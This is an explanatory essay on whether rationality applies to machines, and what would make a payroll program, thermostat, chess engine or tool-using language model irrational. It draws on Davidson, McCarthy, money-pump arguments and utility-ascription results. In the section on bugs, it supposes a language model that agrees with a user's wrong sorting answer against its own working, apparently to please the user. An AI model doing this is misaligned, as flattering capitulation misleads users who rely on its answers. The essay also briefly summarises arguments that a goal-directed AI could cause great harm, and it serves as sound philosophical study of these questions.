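# Does rationality come in degrees, and what would an irrational AI be?

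## What do "rational", "irrational" and "non-rational" mean?

Rationality, in the broadest sense, is the quality of thinking and choosing well. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have produced several different exact definitions of it. The entry on its foundations in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes rationality as one of the most central and least well-defined concepts in the study of the mind.

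It is hard to say what "irrational" means when the word is applied to a machine. In a 2013 online discussion of the essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, one participant argued that research on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do), aims at rational minds. "You could build an irrational AI, but why would you want to?" the participant added. Another replied, half joking, that if "irrational" is defined broadly enough, every ordinary program is already an irrational AGI. A payroll program that pays a dead employee, for example, has made an error, but it is unclear whether it reasoned badly or never reasoned at all. People still discuss the question. Since fall 2025, the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling and the philosopher Brian Hedden have taught a joint course on AI and rationality at MIT, which MIT's school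 of humanities (MIT SHASS) describes in *The philosophical puzzle of rational artificial intelligence*.

### Three verdicts

Something is rational if it meets the standards of rationality, irrational if those standards apply to it but it falls short of them, and non-rational if they do not apply to it. Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, wrote that the non-rational lies outside the scope of reason, while irrationality is "a failure within the house of reason". So only a creature that can reason can be irrational. Davidson took a hint from Thomas Hobbes, who held that only man has the privilege of absurdity.

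A stone that rolls downhill into a greenhouse is non-rational: the standards of rationality don't apply to it, so it hasn't made a mistake. It also never contradicts itself or acts against its own judgement, because it has no judgement to act against. Consistency therefore isn't enough to make something rational unless those standards apply to it.

A sleeping person is a harder case. She draws no conclusions and makes no choices, and her snoring is as non-rational as the rolling of the stone. Yet she still believes that her train leaves at seven, intends to catch it, and knows that she set the alarm for eight, and that combination is as irrational while she sleeps as it was at bedtime. Her standing beliefs and plans can therefore be irrational even though what she is doing is non-rational. "Irrational AI" is ambiguous in a similar way, since it may mean a system whose whole design is faulty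 or a sound system that is temporarily behaving irrationally.

Most people would call someone irrational if she resolved on Sunday to run every morning but stayed in bed on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. On the traditional view, she acts against her own judgement of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia. Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is typically a failure to act on one's intentions instead. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains that he counted only cases in which the person should not have revised the intention. If she wakes with a fever, she is right to skip the run. If she stays in bed because it is warm, she gives in to the temptation that the resolution was meant to defeat. She may even have persuaded herself that running is overrated, in which case she abandons her resolution too readily without acting against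 her judgement. *What in the world is weakness of will?* upholds this distinction but concedes that Holton went too far in claiming that ordinary speakers use "weakness of will" to mean only giving up a resolution too readily. On either account, whether she is irrational depends on judgements and intentions that she actually has.

There is a limit to how irrational anything can be. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, to credit a person, an animal or an AI with a belief or desire is already to expect it to act rationally in light of that belief or desire. If a system's behaviour showed no such pattern, an observer would have no grounds for saying that it acted against its beliefs, so a totally irrational mind would be hard to tell from a non-rational object.

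People disagree about where the standards of rationality begin to apply, even among living things. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, asks whether it makes sense to apply decision theory to slime mould, which forages without a brain. She also separates two questions about AI systems that people often confuse. Whether to credit a system with reasoning or decision-making is largely a conceptual question, but whether its behaviour conforms to the norms of logic, probability and decision theory is an empirical one. Researchers can therefore count a system's contradictions before settling whether they are failures of reasoning or more like misprints.

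### Beliefs and goals

Nearly every discussion of rationality uses two standards. Instrumental rationality means choosing what serves one's goals, given what one believes. Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that the evidence supports. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined the two by defining rational behaviour as behaviour that systematically promotes either accurate beliefs about the world or the achievement of goals. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* applies this definition to language models.

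A person can be irrational in what they believe without being irrational in what they choose, and vice versa. An investor who thinks that horoscopes forecast share prices, and buys the shares they favour, chooses sensibly given that belief, but the belief itself is irrational. A doctor who reads the evidence on smoking correctly and wants her health above everything else, yet lights another cigarette, is irrational only in her choice.

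The two senses of "rational" can conflict. One participant in the discussion of *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* pointed out that a mind may achieve more of what it wants by refusing to accept a sound argument, as when a man's job depends on his not understanding something. Another replied that this could only be "instrumentally" rational, since nobody considers people who shield a belief from evidence a model of reason. Each was right about a different sense of the word. The instrumental sense also doesn't evaluate the goals themselves. According to a further comment, people who pursue an arbitrary goal obsessively and efficiently tend to be called monomaniacs, and criticising their goal requires a broader notion than efficiency.

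### Coherence and responding to reasons

Philosophers also distinguish structural rationality, or coherence among a person's attitudes, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to reasons. The distinction applies to both beliefs and goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) uses these terms and gives an example of each kind of failure. A woman who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, and does not intend to get on her bike is structurally irrational, because her attitudes conflict. A man who intends to stake his life savings on a horse race may have fully coherent attitudes, but he fails to respond correctly to the reasons against the bet, which include the odds and all that he stands to lose.

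Judging whether beliefs are coherent takes much less information than judging whether someone responds well to reasons. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should give up, but both can see that he should not hold the two together. An examiner could look for this kind of incoherence in an AI system from its answers alone. To tell whether the system responded well to reasons, she would also need to know what information it had.

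Philosophers disagree about what coherence requires of someone who lacks it. The encyclopedia's example is Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life but does not intend to do it. On a "narrow-scope" reading, her belief means that rationality requires her to form the intention. On a "wide-scope" reading, rationality forbids only the combination of having the belief and lacking the intention, so she can comply by dropping the belief. The wide-scope reading therefore avoids the grotesque result that she must intend to extinguish human life. Critics object that it treats both ways of complying as equally rational, when forming an intention because one judges an act right seems more rational than giving up the judgement merely because the intention is missing.

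Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* (2021) argues that coherence is a genuine kind of rationality that can't be reduced to responding to reasons. Other philosophers hold that incoherence matters only because it guarantees a failure to respond to reasons somewhere. Their view is more plausible for flat contradictions, since no evidence could support both halves, and less so for degrees of belief. Suppose the evidence permits a forecaster to put the chance of rain at either 0.60 or 0.61, and so the chance of no rain at either 0.40 or 0.39. If she chooses 0.61 for rain and 0.40 for no rain, the evidence permits each number, but she is incoherent because they add up to 1.01. Those who disagree with Worsnip can reply that evidence never leaves such a choice between precise figures.

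The two kinds of rationality are also independent in the other direction, since a person can be coherent without responding correctly to her evidence. Fogal and Worsnip defend a deep distinction between the two kinds in *Which Reasons?*. For example, a baseball fan might sincerely overestimate her evidence that her team will win today. Her attitudes are consistent with one another, but her belief is stronger than her evidence supports.

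Worsnip also proposes an account of what all incoherent combinations of attitudes share. As Way (2022) describes it in a review of *Fitting Things Together*, a set of attitudes is incoherent if it is part of the nature of those attitudes that anyone who holds them is disposed to revise at least one on becoming fully aware of them together. Way objects that this test seems to count too many people as incoherent. Someone who believes one thing, and believes that it implies another, would ordinarily accept the second on thinking about it. The account therefore seems to make her incoherent even if she never considers the second, although many philosophers deny that coherence requires people to believe all the consequences of their beliefs. Way also wonders what makes coherence and responsiveness to reasons two forms of one thing.

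A database may store two incompatible birth dates for the same customer and have no tendency to alter either. By Worsnip's test, the entries are a data error rather than a pair of incoherent beliefs, because without that tendency they are not beliefs of the relevant kind.

### Agents, policies and expected utility

Economists and AI researchers usually start from a leaner vocabulary. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The definition is thin enough to admit a thermostat, so it does not decide which of the three verdicts a system deserves. A policy is the rule that says what a system does after each possible history of inputs. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly the agent prefers them, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

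expected utility = (probability of outcome 1 × its utility) + (probability of outcome 2 × its utility) + …

Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a courtyard or go round the block. The courtyard gate is open with probability 0.7, in which case the parcel arrives early, with utility 10. Otherwise the gate is locked and the parcel arrives late, with utility 2. Going round the block always has utility 7. The courtyard route has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so the robot should take it. If the robot's camera shows workmen at the gate and the probability that the gate is locked rises to 0.5, the expected utility drops to 6 and the robot should go round. The rule "take the courtyard unless there are workmen at the gate" is a simple policy.

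The example involves both standards from the earlier section. The epistemic standard applies to whether 0.3 is the right probability given what the robot has observed, and the instrumental standard applies to its preference for 7.6 over 7. A robot that takes the courtyard and finds the gate locked has had bad luck, but it was not necessarily irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Lois, who eats fish that she has no way of knowing contains salmonella. Because the options have numerical values, some bad choices may also seem less irrational than others, which raises the separate question of whether the word "irrational" allows degrees.

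Expected Utility Theory requires a rational agent to rank prospects by their expected utility. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, each of which describes everything about the world that the agent cares about. The theory requires preferences to be coherent but does not specify which outcomes to value, so an agent with cruel or silly tastes can fully satisfy it.

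### Cyclic preferences and the money pump

The theory implies that preferences must be transitive, meaning that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If the agent instead prefers C to A, no utility function can represent the resulting cycle, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

The money pump is an argument that such an agent is irrational as well as awkward to model. In it, the agent owns A, and a trader charges one cent for every exchange.

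1. The agent prefers C to A, so it gives up A and a cent for C.
2. It prefers B to C, so it gives up C and a cent for B.
3. It prefers A to B, so it gives up B and a cent for A.

The agent now owns what it owned at the start but is three cents poorer. A hundred rounds would cost it three dollars. It accepted each trade willingly, and nobody deceived it.

The argument works only if the agent values the difference between A and B at more than a cent. One can lower the fee, but *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that there may be no payment small enough. Replacing the cent with a tiny chance of losing a dollar does not solve the problem, because a physical device has to produce that chance, and no device can make it arbitrarily small.

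An agent can also avoid the money pump by looking ahead. Suppose it knows the three offers in advance, and that a refusal ends the trading. Once it held B, it would pay to get A, so accepting B at the second step means ending up with A. It prefers C to A, so it refuses the second trade and keeps C, having paid a single cent for something it wanted more. The simple story therefore falls short of the stricter standard in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which requires that an otherwise rational agent pay for what it could have kept for free while knowing in advance what decision problem it faces. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) accordingly presents a different sequence of offers, meant to exploit agents who do look ahead.

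Even a money pump that works doesn't settle why the preferences are irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think the loss only reveals the irrationality. The trader would have to know the agent's whole mind and will almost certainly never turn up, and a purely hypothetical loss doesn't seem like the sort of thing that could make someone irrational now. Money pumps also don't apply to every kind of incoherence. If a woman judges that she ought to get up and run but stays in bed, there is no obvious way to extract money from her merely because of that.

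## Is an ordinary computer program an irrational agent?

An ordinary computer program is usually not an irrational agent. A program can be irrational only if the standards of rationality apply to it, and there is little reason to think they apply to most ordinary software. Programs that pursue a goal over many steps are harder to classify. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several tests for distinguishing an agent or a thinker from a mere mechanism, and these tests give different results even for a thermostat.

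Four programs can serve as test cases. A payroll program calculates wages once a month. A thermostat switches a heater on and off. A chess engine searches possible sequences of moves and plays the move with the highest score. A language model with tools can search for flights, read a calendar and book a ticket, and it receives the result of each step before taking the next.

### Agent or mere program?

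Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to distinguish software agents from programs in general and found that existing definitions often failed to do so. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for instance, defined an agent in their AI textbook as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. If receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, every program qualifies. Franklin and Graesser also quote four conditions from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings: an agent operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes and takes the initiative. They wondered what these conditions would imply for their running example, a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive language for communicating.

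In their own definition, an autonomous agent is a system that

1. sits within an environment and is part of it,
2. senses that environment,
3. acts on it,
4. does so over time,
5. pursues its own agenda, and
6. acts so as to affect what it will sense in the future.

The agenda clause is easier to satisfy than it seems, because a designer may have built the agenda in. The environment clause makes agency depend on surroundings, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

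A payroll program arguably senses the world through its input and acts on it through its output. But Franklin and Graesser held that it does not meet their definition of an agent, because its output does not normally affect what it reads later, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A thermostat meets every condition in the definition. It reads the temperature, switches the heater, and then reads a temperature that the switching has changed. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat is an agent, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes, and they counted bacteria as agents too.

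The same task can be done by a program that counts as an agent or by one that doesn't. A spell checker run on a finished document fails to qualify for the same reasons as the payroll program, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types may well qualify. A chess engine that evaluates one position on request and then stops is like the first spell checker. Over a whole game it is more like the second, because its earlier moves help determine the positions it receives. A language model that answers a single question is also a poor candidate, but one that is booking a trip is a better one, because its searches and purchases determine what it reads next.

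The verdict on payroll software is also open to doubt. Many payroll programs carry forward the year's running totals of pay and tax, so March's output becomes part of April's input. If such a program also starts itself on the last Friday of each month, it nearly satisfies all six clauses. Franklin and Graesser expected borderline cases like this because they thought real-world concepts have fuzzy edges. In any case, their definition requires an agenda but no beliefs, so a system can meet it without being capable of reasoning badly.

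### When it helps to credit a machine with beliefs

One could in principle predict a chess engine's next move from its circuits or code, but the work would be enormous. A human opponent assumes that the engine is trying to win and knows where the pieces are, and so expects it to capture an undefended queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. On the resulting view of agency, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) summarise it in *Discovering Agents*, a system is an agent if one can usefully understand its behaviour as trying to optimise an objective.

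John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended a similar view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair it. He thought ascription was most useful for complicated machines whose workings are unknown, although it is most straightforward for simple machines whose workings are known.

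McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He credited it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about anything else, not even about whether the heat is on. The philosopher John Searle made fun of the idea in a 1983 passage, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), saying that he admired McCarthy's courage. But McCarthy had already conceded that nobody needs the notion of belief to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke.

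The practical case for ascribing beliefs is stronger for larger systems. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the flow of water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. McCarthy also considered a shared computer whose operating system refuses to run somebody's job. An engineer can ask whether the system believes that the user has exhausted his quota, or that the job needs an unavailable resource, and can often check these hypotheses while knowing little about the code.

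Payroll software works the same way. If a program pays a dead employee, it is natural to say that the program "thinks" she is still on the staff. Even if the program has no mind, this description is useful because it leads the engineer to look for a missing entry in the personnel records rather than a fault in the arithmetic.

McCarthy set conditions for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The ascribed beliefs should include their own obvious consequences, be as consistent as possible, and change sensibly as new information arrives. They should be economical, so that a stone gets none. They should also make the machine's behaviour "somewhat rational", meaning that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. A degree of rationality is therefore built into the method. This leaves open whether an observer could make any program look rational by picking a goal to suit its behaviour.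 McCarthy nevertheless expected that people would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as they do to one another.

### Must a program be largely rational before it can be irrational?

Davidson's view that irrationality is a failure within reason rests on an argument about what beliefs are. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson treats having propositional attitudes as the mark of a rational creature. These are beliefs, desires, intentions and other attitudes towards something that could be true or false. A creature whose attitudes are confused, contradictory or absurd still counts as rational in this sense, but Davidson thought that very few things have such attitudes at all.

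He gave the reason in "Incoherence and Irrationality", a 1985 essay that appears in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004). The argument has three steps:

1. What makes a belief the belief it is, rather than some other, is partly its relations to other attitudes. A belief that it is about to rain would hardly be that belief if it had no tendency to make someone who wanted to stay dry pick up an umbrella.
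2. A creature can therefore have one belief only if it has many attitudes that mostly fit together.
3. A creature is irrational when some of its attitudes depart from the standards that its own thinking generally follows. So only a creature that is already largely rational can be irrational.

This is why a totally irrational mind would be hard to tell from a non-rational object. Davidson illustrated the third step with an afternoon in Princeton when he walked into his neighbour's house and took it for his own. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it kind of her. When he noticed unfamiliar furniture, he supposed that his wife had bought it. In his view, he was irrational because he kept inventing odd explanations when, by his own standards, he should have begun to consider other hypotheses. The mistake about the house was not itself irrational, because he held that no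 single factual belief is, however wrong. A delivery robot that enters the wrong house makes the same factual error, but it is irrational only if it has standards for revising its beliefs and fails to follow them.

Davidson applied his view to computers in 1990. He thought that people speak metaphorically when they say that a computer plays chess. To play, one must want to win, which requires a general idea of what winning is and therefore some grasp of rules and games. A timetable computer can show a traveller that a flight leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. It represents this information but doesn't know it, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson saw no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't think, but it would need most of the basic information that people have, and it would have to have learned from causal contact with the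 world.

Davidson's argument clearly implies that payroll software's errors are non-rational, because the software has nothing like the required background. He and McCarthy disagree about the thermostat, because Davidson thought that nothing could have just three beliefs, while McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time and refused to consider objections of the form "unless it also does X". Yet even on McCarthy's view, the thermostat can hardly be irrational. It is in only one of its three states at a time, so it can't contradict itself. If its sensor is faulty, it acts sensibly on a false belief. If the wires to the furnace have been cut, it knows that the room is cold but can't do anything about it.

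Language models have much of the background that the timetable computer lacked. A current model can explain what a flight is, where Turin is and which day follows Monday. Davidson's other requirements are harder for it to meet. He objected to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine by typed messages, because the judge can't see how the machine's words connect with things in the world, and the programmer might have supplied all the meaning. A model that books a seat and then checks the confirmation lets an observer see some of those connections. But Davidson also thought that a thinking artefact would have to resemble a person physically in important ways and have a suitable history, and a model trained mostly on text probably would not have satisfied him.

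Davidson also held that nothing has beliefs unless it can recognise that one of its beliefs was mistaken. Murphy's lecture notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with a male wasp that copulates with an orchid whose lip resembles a female wasp. The wasp has no belief that it could discover to be false, whereas a man deceived by such a plant could find out that he had been wrong. A language model behaves more like the man when it receives an error message, calls its earlier command a mistake and issues a corrected one. A sceptic can answer that the model has only produced the sentences that people write after making mistakes.

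Other philosophers have questioned how much rationality an agent needs. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argued that an agent can be imperfect at deduction, and that philosophers had too readily accepted idealised standards. Stich (1985) rejected philosophical arguments that no experiment could show people to be irrational, and cited studies in which people appear to systematically violate norms of reasoning. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, described a possible part of a mind that would be irrational enough to challenge the rule that we should interpret others as mostly rational.

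These objections concern how much coherence Davidson could demand, and he denied that there was any definite list of basic principles. The weaker conclusion that a system needs some coherence before it can be irrational is easier to defend. It still excludes the payroll program, but it would not exclude a language model merely because the model contradicts itself fairly often.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

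Kenton and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects, a test that does not begin with beliefs. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. However, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

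Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chance of getting the cheese is therefore

heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

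heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts heading left, its behaviour depends on what its actions achieve. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The mouse should then head away from the cheese to reach it.

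The experimenter can also distinguish the mouse's goals from its means by stopping its position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy is frozen once training ends.

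The payroll program fails for the same reason. If the bank started sending every payment to the wrong account, the program would keep issuing them until somebody changed it. The result for a chess engine is mixed. If a programmer edits the rules in its search so that knights move differently, it will choose different moves without anyone redesigning the search. But it will carry on as before if the rules change only on the board.

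A tool-using language model is hard to classify because its trained weights are frozen, yet it can respond to what it reads. If a user told it that the "delete" command now only archives files, or if it discovered this from a command's output, it could plan differently. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell them about such a change in ordinary language, and the same is true of the model.

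Whether the model's policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. If a policy specifies a response to every possible history of inputs, the model has kept its policy and received a new input. But by that definition, a mouse that learns where the cheese has gone may also have kept its policy, since its way of learning was part of the policy from the start. The test therefore needs a boundary between learning a policy and carrying it out, which is easy to draw for a thermostat but not for a system that learns while it acts.

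*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism. Kenton and colleagues' procedure relies on separate variables for the mechanisms behind events, such as the rule by which the mouse decides, but they don't define what makes something a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same situation with or without those variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of the drawings. The paper also criticizes the procedure as theoretical and hard to apply.

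The test also can't distinguish an irrational agent from something that isn't an agent, since either may fail to adapt. The proof that the procedure correctly identifies every agent and its goals assumes that each agent maximises expected utility in every situation. If a mouse kept heading right long after the cheese had moved, the experimenter would classify it as a non-agent, like a rock, although one could equally call it an irrational agent.

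### Bugs and irrationality

An irrational system fails by its own standard, so a program that fails only by its designer's standard has a bug but is not irrational. Suppose a program is meant to put numbers in ascending order but compares them as text, one character at a time. Given 9, 10 and 2, it prints 10, 2, 9, because the character "1" comes before "2" and "2" before "9". This is a bug because the designer wanted numerical order, but nothing in the program represents that order, and the program followed its own rule perfectly.

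McCarthy's method leads to the same answer. He noted that people can often correct a fault by diagnosing it as a false belief. One might say that the sorting program believes that 10 is smaller than 9. Given that belief, it does exactly what it should, so on this diagnosis it is mistaken but not irrational.

Now suppose the program has a second routine that checks whether each number is at least as large as the one before. The check fails and the program records the failure, but it still reports that the list is sorted. This version is closer to irrationality because it contains a standard and a record of having broken it. Davidson would still deny that the program believes anything.

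A chess engine can also have either kind of failure without the other. If a programmer types a minus sign in the wrong place, an engine may count its own losses as gains and give away its pieces. That is a serious bug, but the engine is still choosing well by its own scores. A different engine could fail by its own scores if it correctly found the move with the highest score but, because of an indexing error, played the next move on the list.

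Davidson would not have called even the second engine irrational. He held that in many common cases of irrationality, one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. A young man who believes he has shapely calves only because he wants to have them is irrational, since wanting something to be true is no evidence that it is. A cause with no content, such as a stray electrical pulse, is non-rational. The indexing error is that kind of cause, because it makes the engine play the wrong move without giving it even a bad reason for the move.

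A language model could come closer to Davidson's pattern. It might sort the three numbers correctly, then agree when the user insists that 10 should come first, even though its own working still supports the original answer. If something like a wish to please the user caused it to agree, the case resembles wishful thinking, because the wish has no bearing on which number is larger. McCarthy and Davidson disagree about whether a model can have such a wish.

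It is also less obvious which standard is a language model's own, because its developer, its user and the plan it has written may each set a different one. The clearest case is a model that acts against its own plan. If it writes that the user must arrive by Monday and then books a Tuesday flight without revising that requirement, it has fallen short of a standard that was guiding its choices.

### Verdicts on the four programs

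Franklin and Graesser, McCarthy, and Kenton and colleagues all discussed thermostats. Franklin and Graesser also discussed payroll programs, and Davidson discussed chess computers. The other verdicts below come from applying their tests to cases they didn't discuss.

| Program | Franklin and Graesser: is it an agent? | McCarthy: does it help to ascribe beliefs? | Davidson: does it have beliefs? | Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt? | What are its errors? |
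|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No, unless it runs continually and its output shapes its later input | Sometimes, for tracing faults | No | No, though the people who maintain it would | Non-rational: bugs or bad data |
| Thermostat | Yes | Very little, though it is legitimate | No | No, unless one includes the process that created it | Non-rational: false readings or breakdowns |
| Chess engine | Yes, while it plays a game | Yes, for predicting its moves | No | Only to changes that reach the rules in its search | Usually bugs; irrational at most when it plays against its own scores |
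| Language model with tools | Yes, while it carries out a task | Yes, for predicting and correcting it | Doubtful | Yes within a task, if learning from what it reads counts as a change of policy | Possibly irrational, when it acts against its own stated plan |

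## Can any program be called rational by choosing the right goal?

An observer can call any program rational if they are free to ascribe any goal to it. Every policy perfectly maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. McCarthy's method of ascribing beliefs and goals to machines therefore needs some restriction on the goals. Researchers have proposed several restrictions, but all of them leave some choice to the observer.

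### A utility function for every policy

A history is a complete record of what a system received and what it did. Take any policy that doesn't involve chance, and define a utility function over histories:

utility of a history = 1 if every action in it is the one that the policy takes at that point, and 0 otherwise

The policy maximises expected utility by this measure, as three steps show:

1. A system that follows the policy always produces a history in which every action matches. The utility is 1 whatever inputs arrive, so the expected utility is 1.
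2. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can have an expected utility above 1.
3. The policy therefore does at least as well as any alternative, and strictly better than any alternative that has some chance of acting differently.

If a policy sometimes chooses at random, we can count every action it might take as a match. The policy still gets the maximum score, but other policies may tie with it.

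A vending machine can either drop a chocolate bar or wait. A working machine drops a bar when someone presses the button after paying, and otherwise waits. Suppose nine customers in ten insert a coin and then press the button, while the tenth presses the button twice without paying. If the utility function rewards doing what the working machine would do, three possible machines score as follows.

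| Machine | Customer pays, then presses | Customer presses twice without paying | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Waits, drops: 1 | Waits, waits: 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 |
| Drops a bar at every press | Waits, drops: 1 | Drops, drops: 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Jammed, never drops a bar | Waits, waits: 0 | Waits, waits: 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The jammed machine does badly here only because the utility function was copied from a different machine's behavior. If the function instead gives 1 to the histories in which the machine always waits, the jammed machine has an expected utility of 1 and the working one has 0.1. No machine can malfunction when judged by a function copied from its own behavior.

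The agent that paid three cents to trade from A back to A can be called rational in the same way. If outcomes are whole histories rather than just A, B and C, then keeping A and getting it back after three trades are different outcomes, and a utility function can rank the second higher. The money pump shows that something is wrong only if that difference doesn't matter to the agent, and we can't tell that from its trades alone.

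A copied goal is useless for prediction because an observer has to know what the policy does before writing the function down. Someone who has never seen the machine receive a foreign coin can't use its "goal" to predict what it will do with one.

### Coherence without goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in his essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. The essay disputes the argument that a highly capable AI will not have incoherent preferences that others could exploit with money pumps, so it will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals, and that a very capable system with the wrong goals could do great harm.

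*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reduces his objection to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. Shah didn't formally define "goal-directed", and the reply uses the word in its intuitive sense. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature isn't trying to get anything done, but its utility function might return 1 whenever it does what it actually does.

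The reply accepts that Shah's argument is sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Whether capable systems tend to become coherent is a separate question. Shah's argument does show that finding a utility function that fits an AI's behaviour is not enough to deduce that the AI has goals. Someone who expects an AI to pursue goals needs a further reason, for example that its developers train it to bring about particular results.

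### Programs that want whatever they print

Manheim, in *Most Minds are Irrational*, reached a similar result for computer programs in general. He imagined a program that scores 1 for giving the desired output, 0 for giving a wrong one, and −1 for crashing or failing to stop within some finite time. If whatever a program outputs is treated as the desired output, every program that always halts is rational. The sorting program that printed 10, 2, 9 then scores 1, because 10, 2, 9 becomes the desired output. Manheim added that no algorithm can compute what fraction of programs halt.

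A program can fail in Manheim's version, since one that freezes scores −1. But it fails because Manheim chose a scoring rule that penalizes not halting. Under the copied utility function, a program that runs forever without printing anything is as successful as any other.

He also considered chess programs that may try to move any piece to any square, where an illegal move counts as conceding the game. Almost all such programs lose to a perfect opponent, so if losing is their goal, they achieve it. But most do so inefficiently, because the simplest way to lose is to make an illegal move at once, and nearly all the other programs are longer and slower than one that does this. Most programs therefore still fail if rationality requires them to be short and fast. Manheim thought this standard stricter than the ordinary one, because a program that always wins at chess is presumably rational even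 if a program twice as fast could do the same.

Manheim doubted that choosing a goal after seeing what a program does captures what people mean by rationally pursuing one. Fixing the goal in advance avoids that problem, but failing to meet the goal is irrational only if the goal is the program's own. For example, the owner of a vending machine can decide in advance that paying customers should get chocolate. If the machine jams, it fails to meet the owner's goal, which makes it broken rather than irrational. To call it irrational, one would need to know what its own goal was.

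### Wants and planning

We can't infer a system's own goal from its behaviour without assuming something about how rational it is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants from how they act, usually so that an AI can help them get it.

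Armstrong and Mindermann divided an agent into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the agent wants it. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with someone's behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that behaviour. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

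Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because there is a planner that produces the person's policy whatever reward function it is given. Pairing planners with reward functions gives at least five accounts of the doctor who wants her health above everything else but lights another cigarette, and all of them fit everything she does.

| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions |
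|---|---|
| Health above everything else | Plans sensibly but gives in to cravings |
| Nothing | Does what she does regardless of what she wants |
| At each moment, to do exactly what she does | Always takes the action she wants most |
| At each moment, to avoid doing exactly what she does | Always takes the action she wants least |
| Ill health above everything else | Reverses all her wants, then plans sensibly but gives in to cravings |

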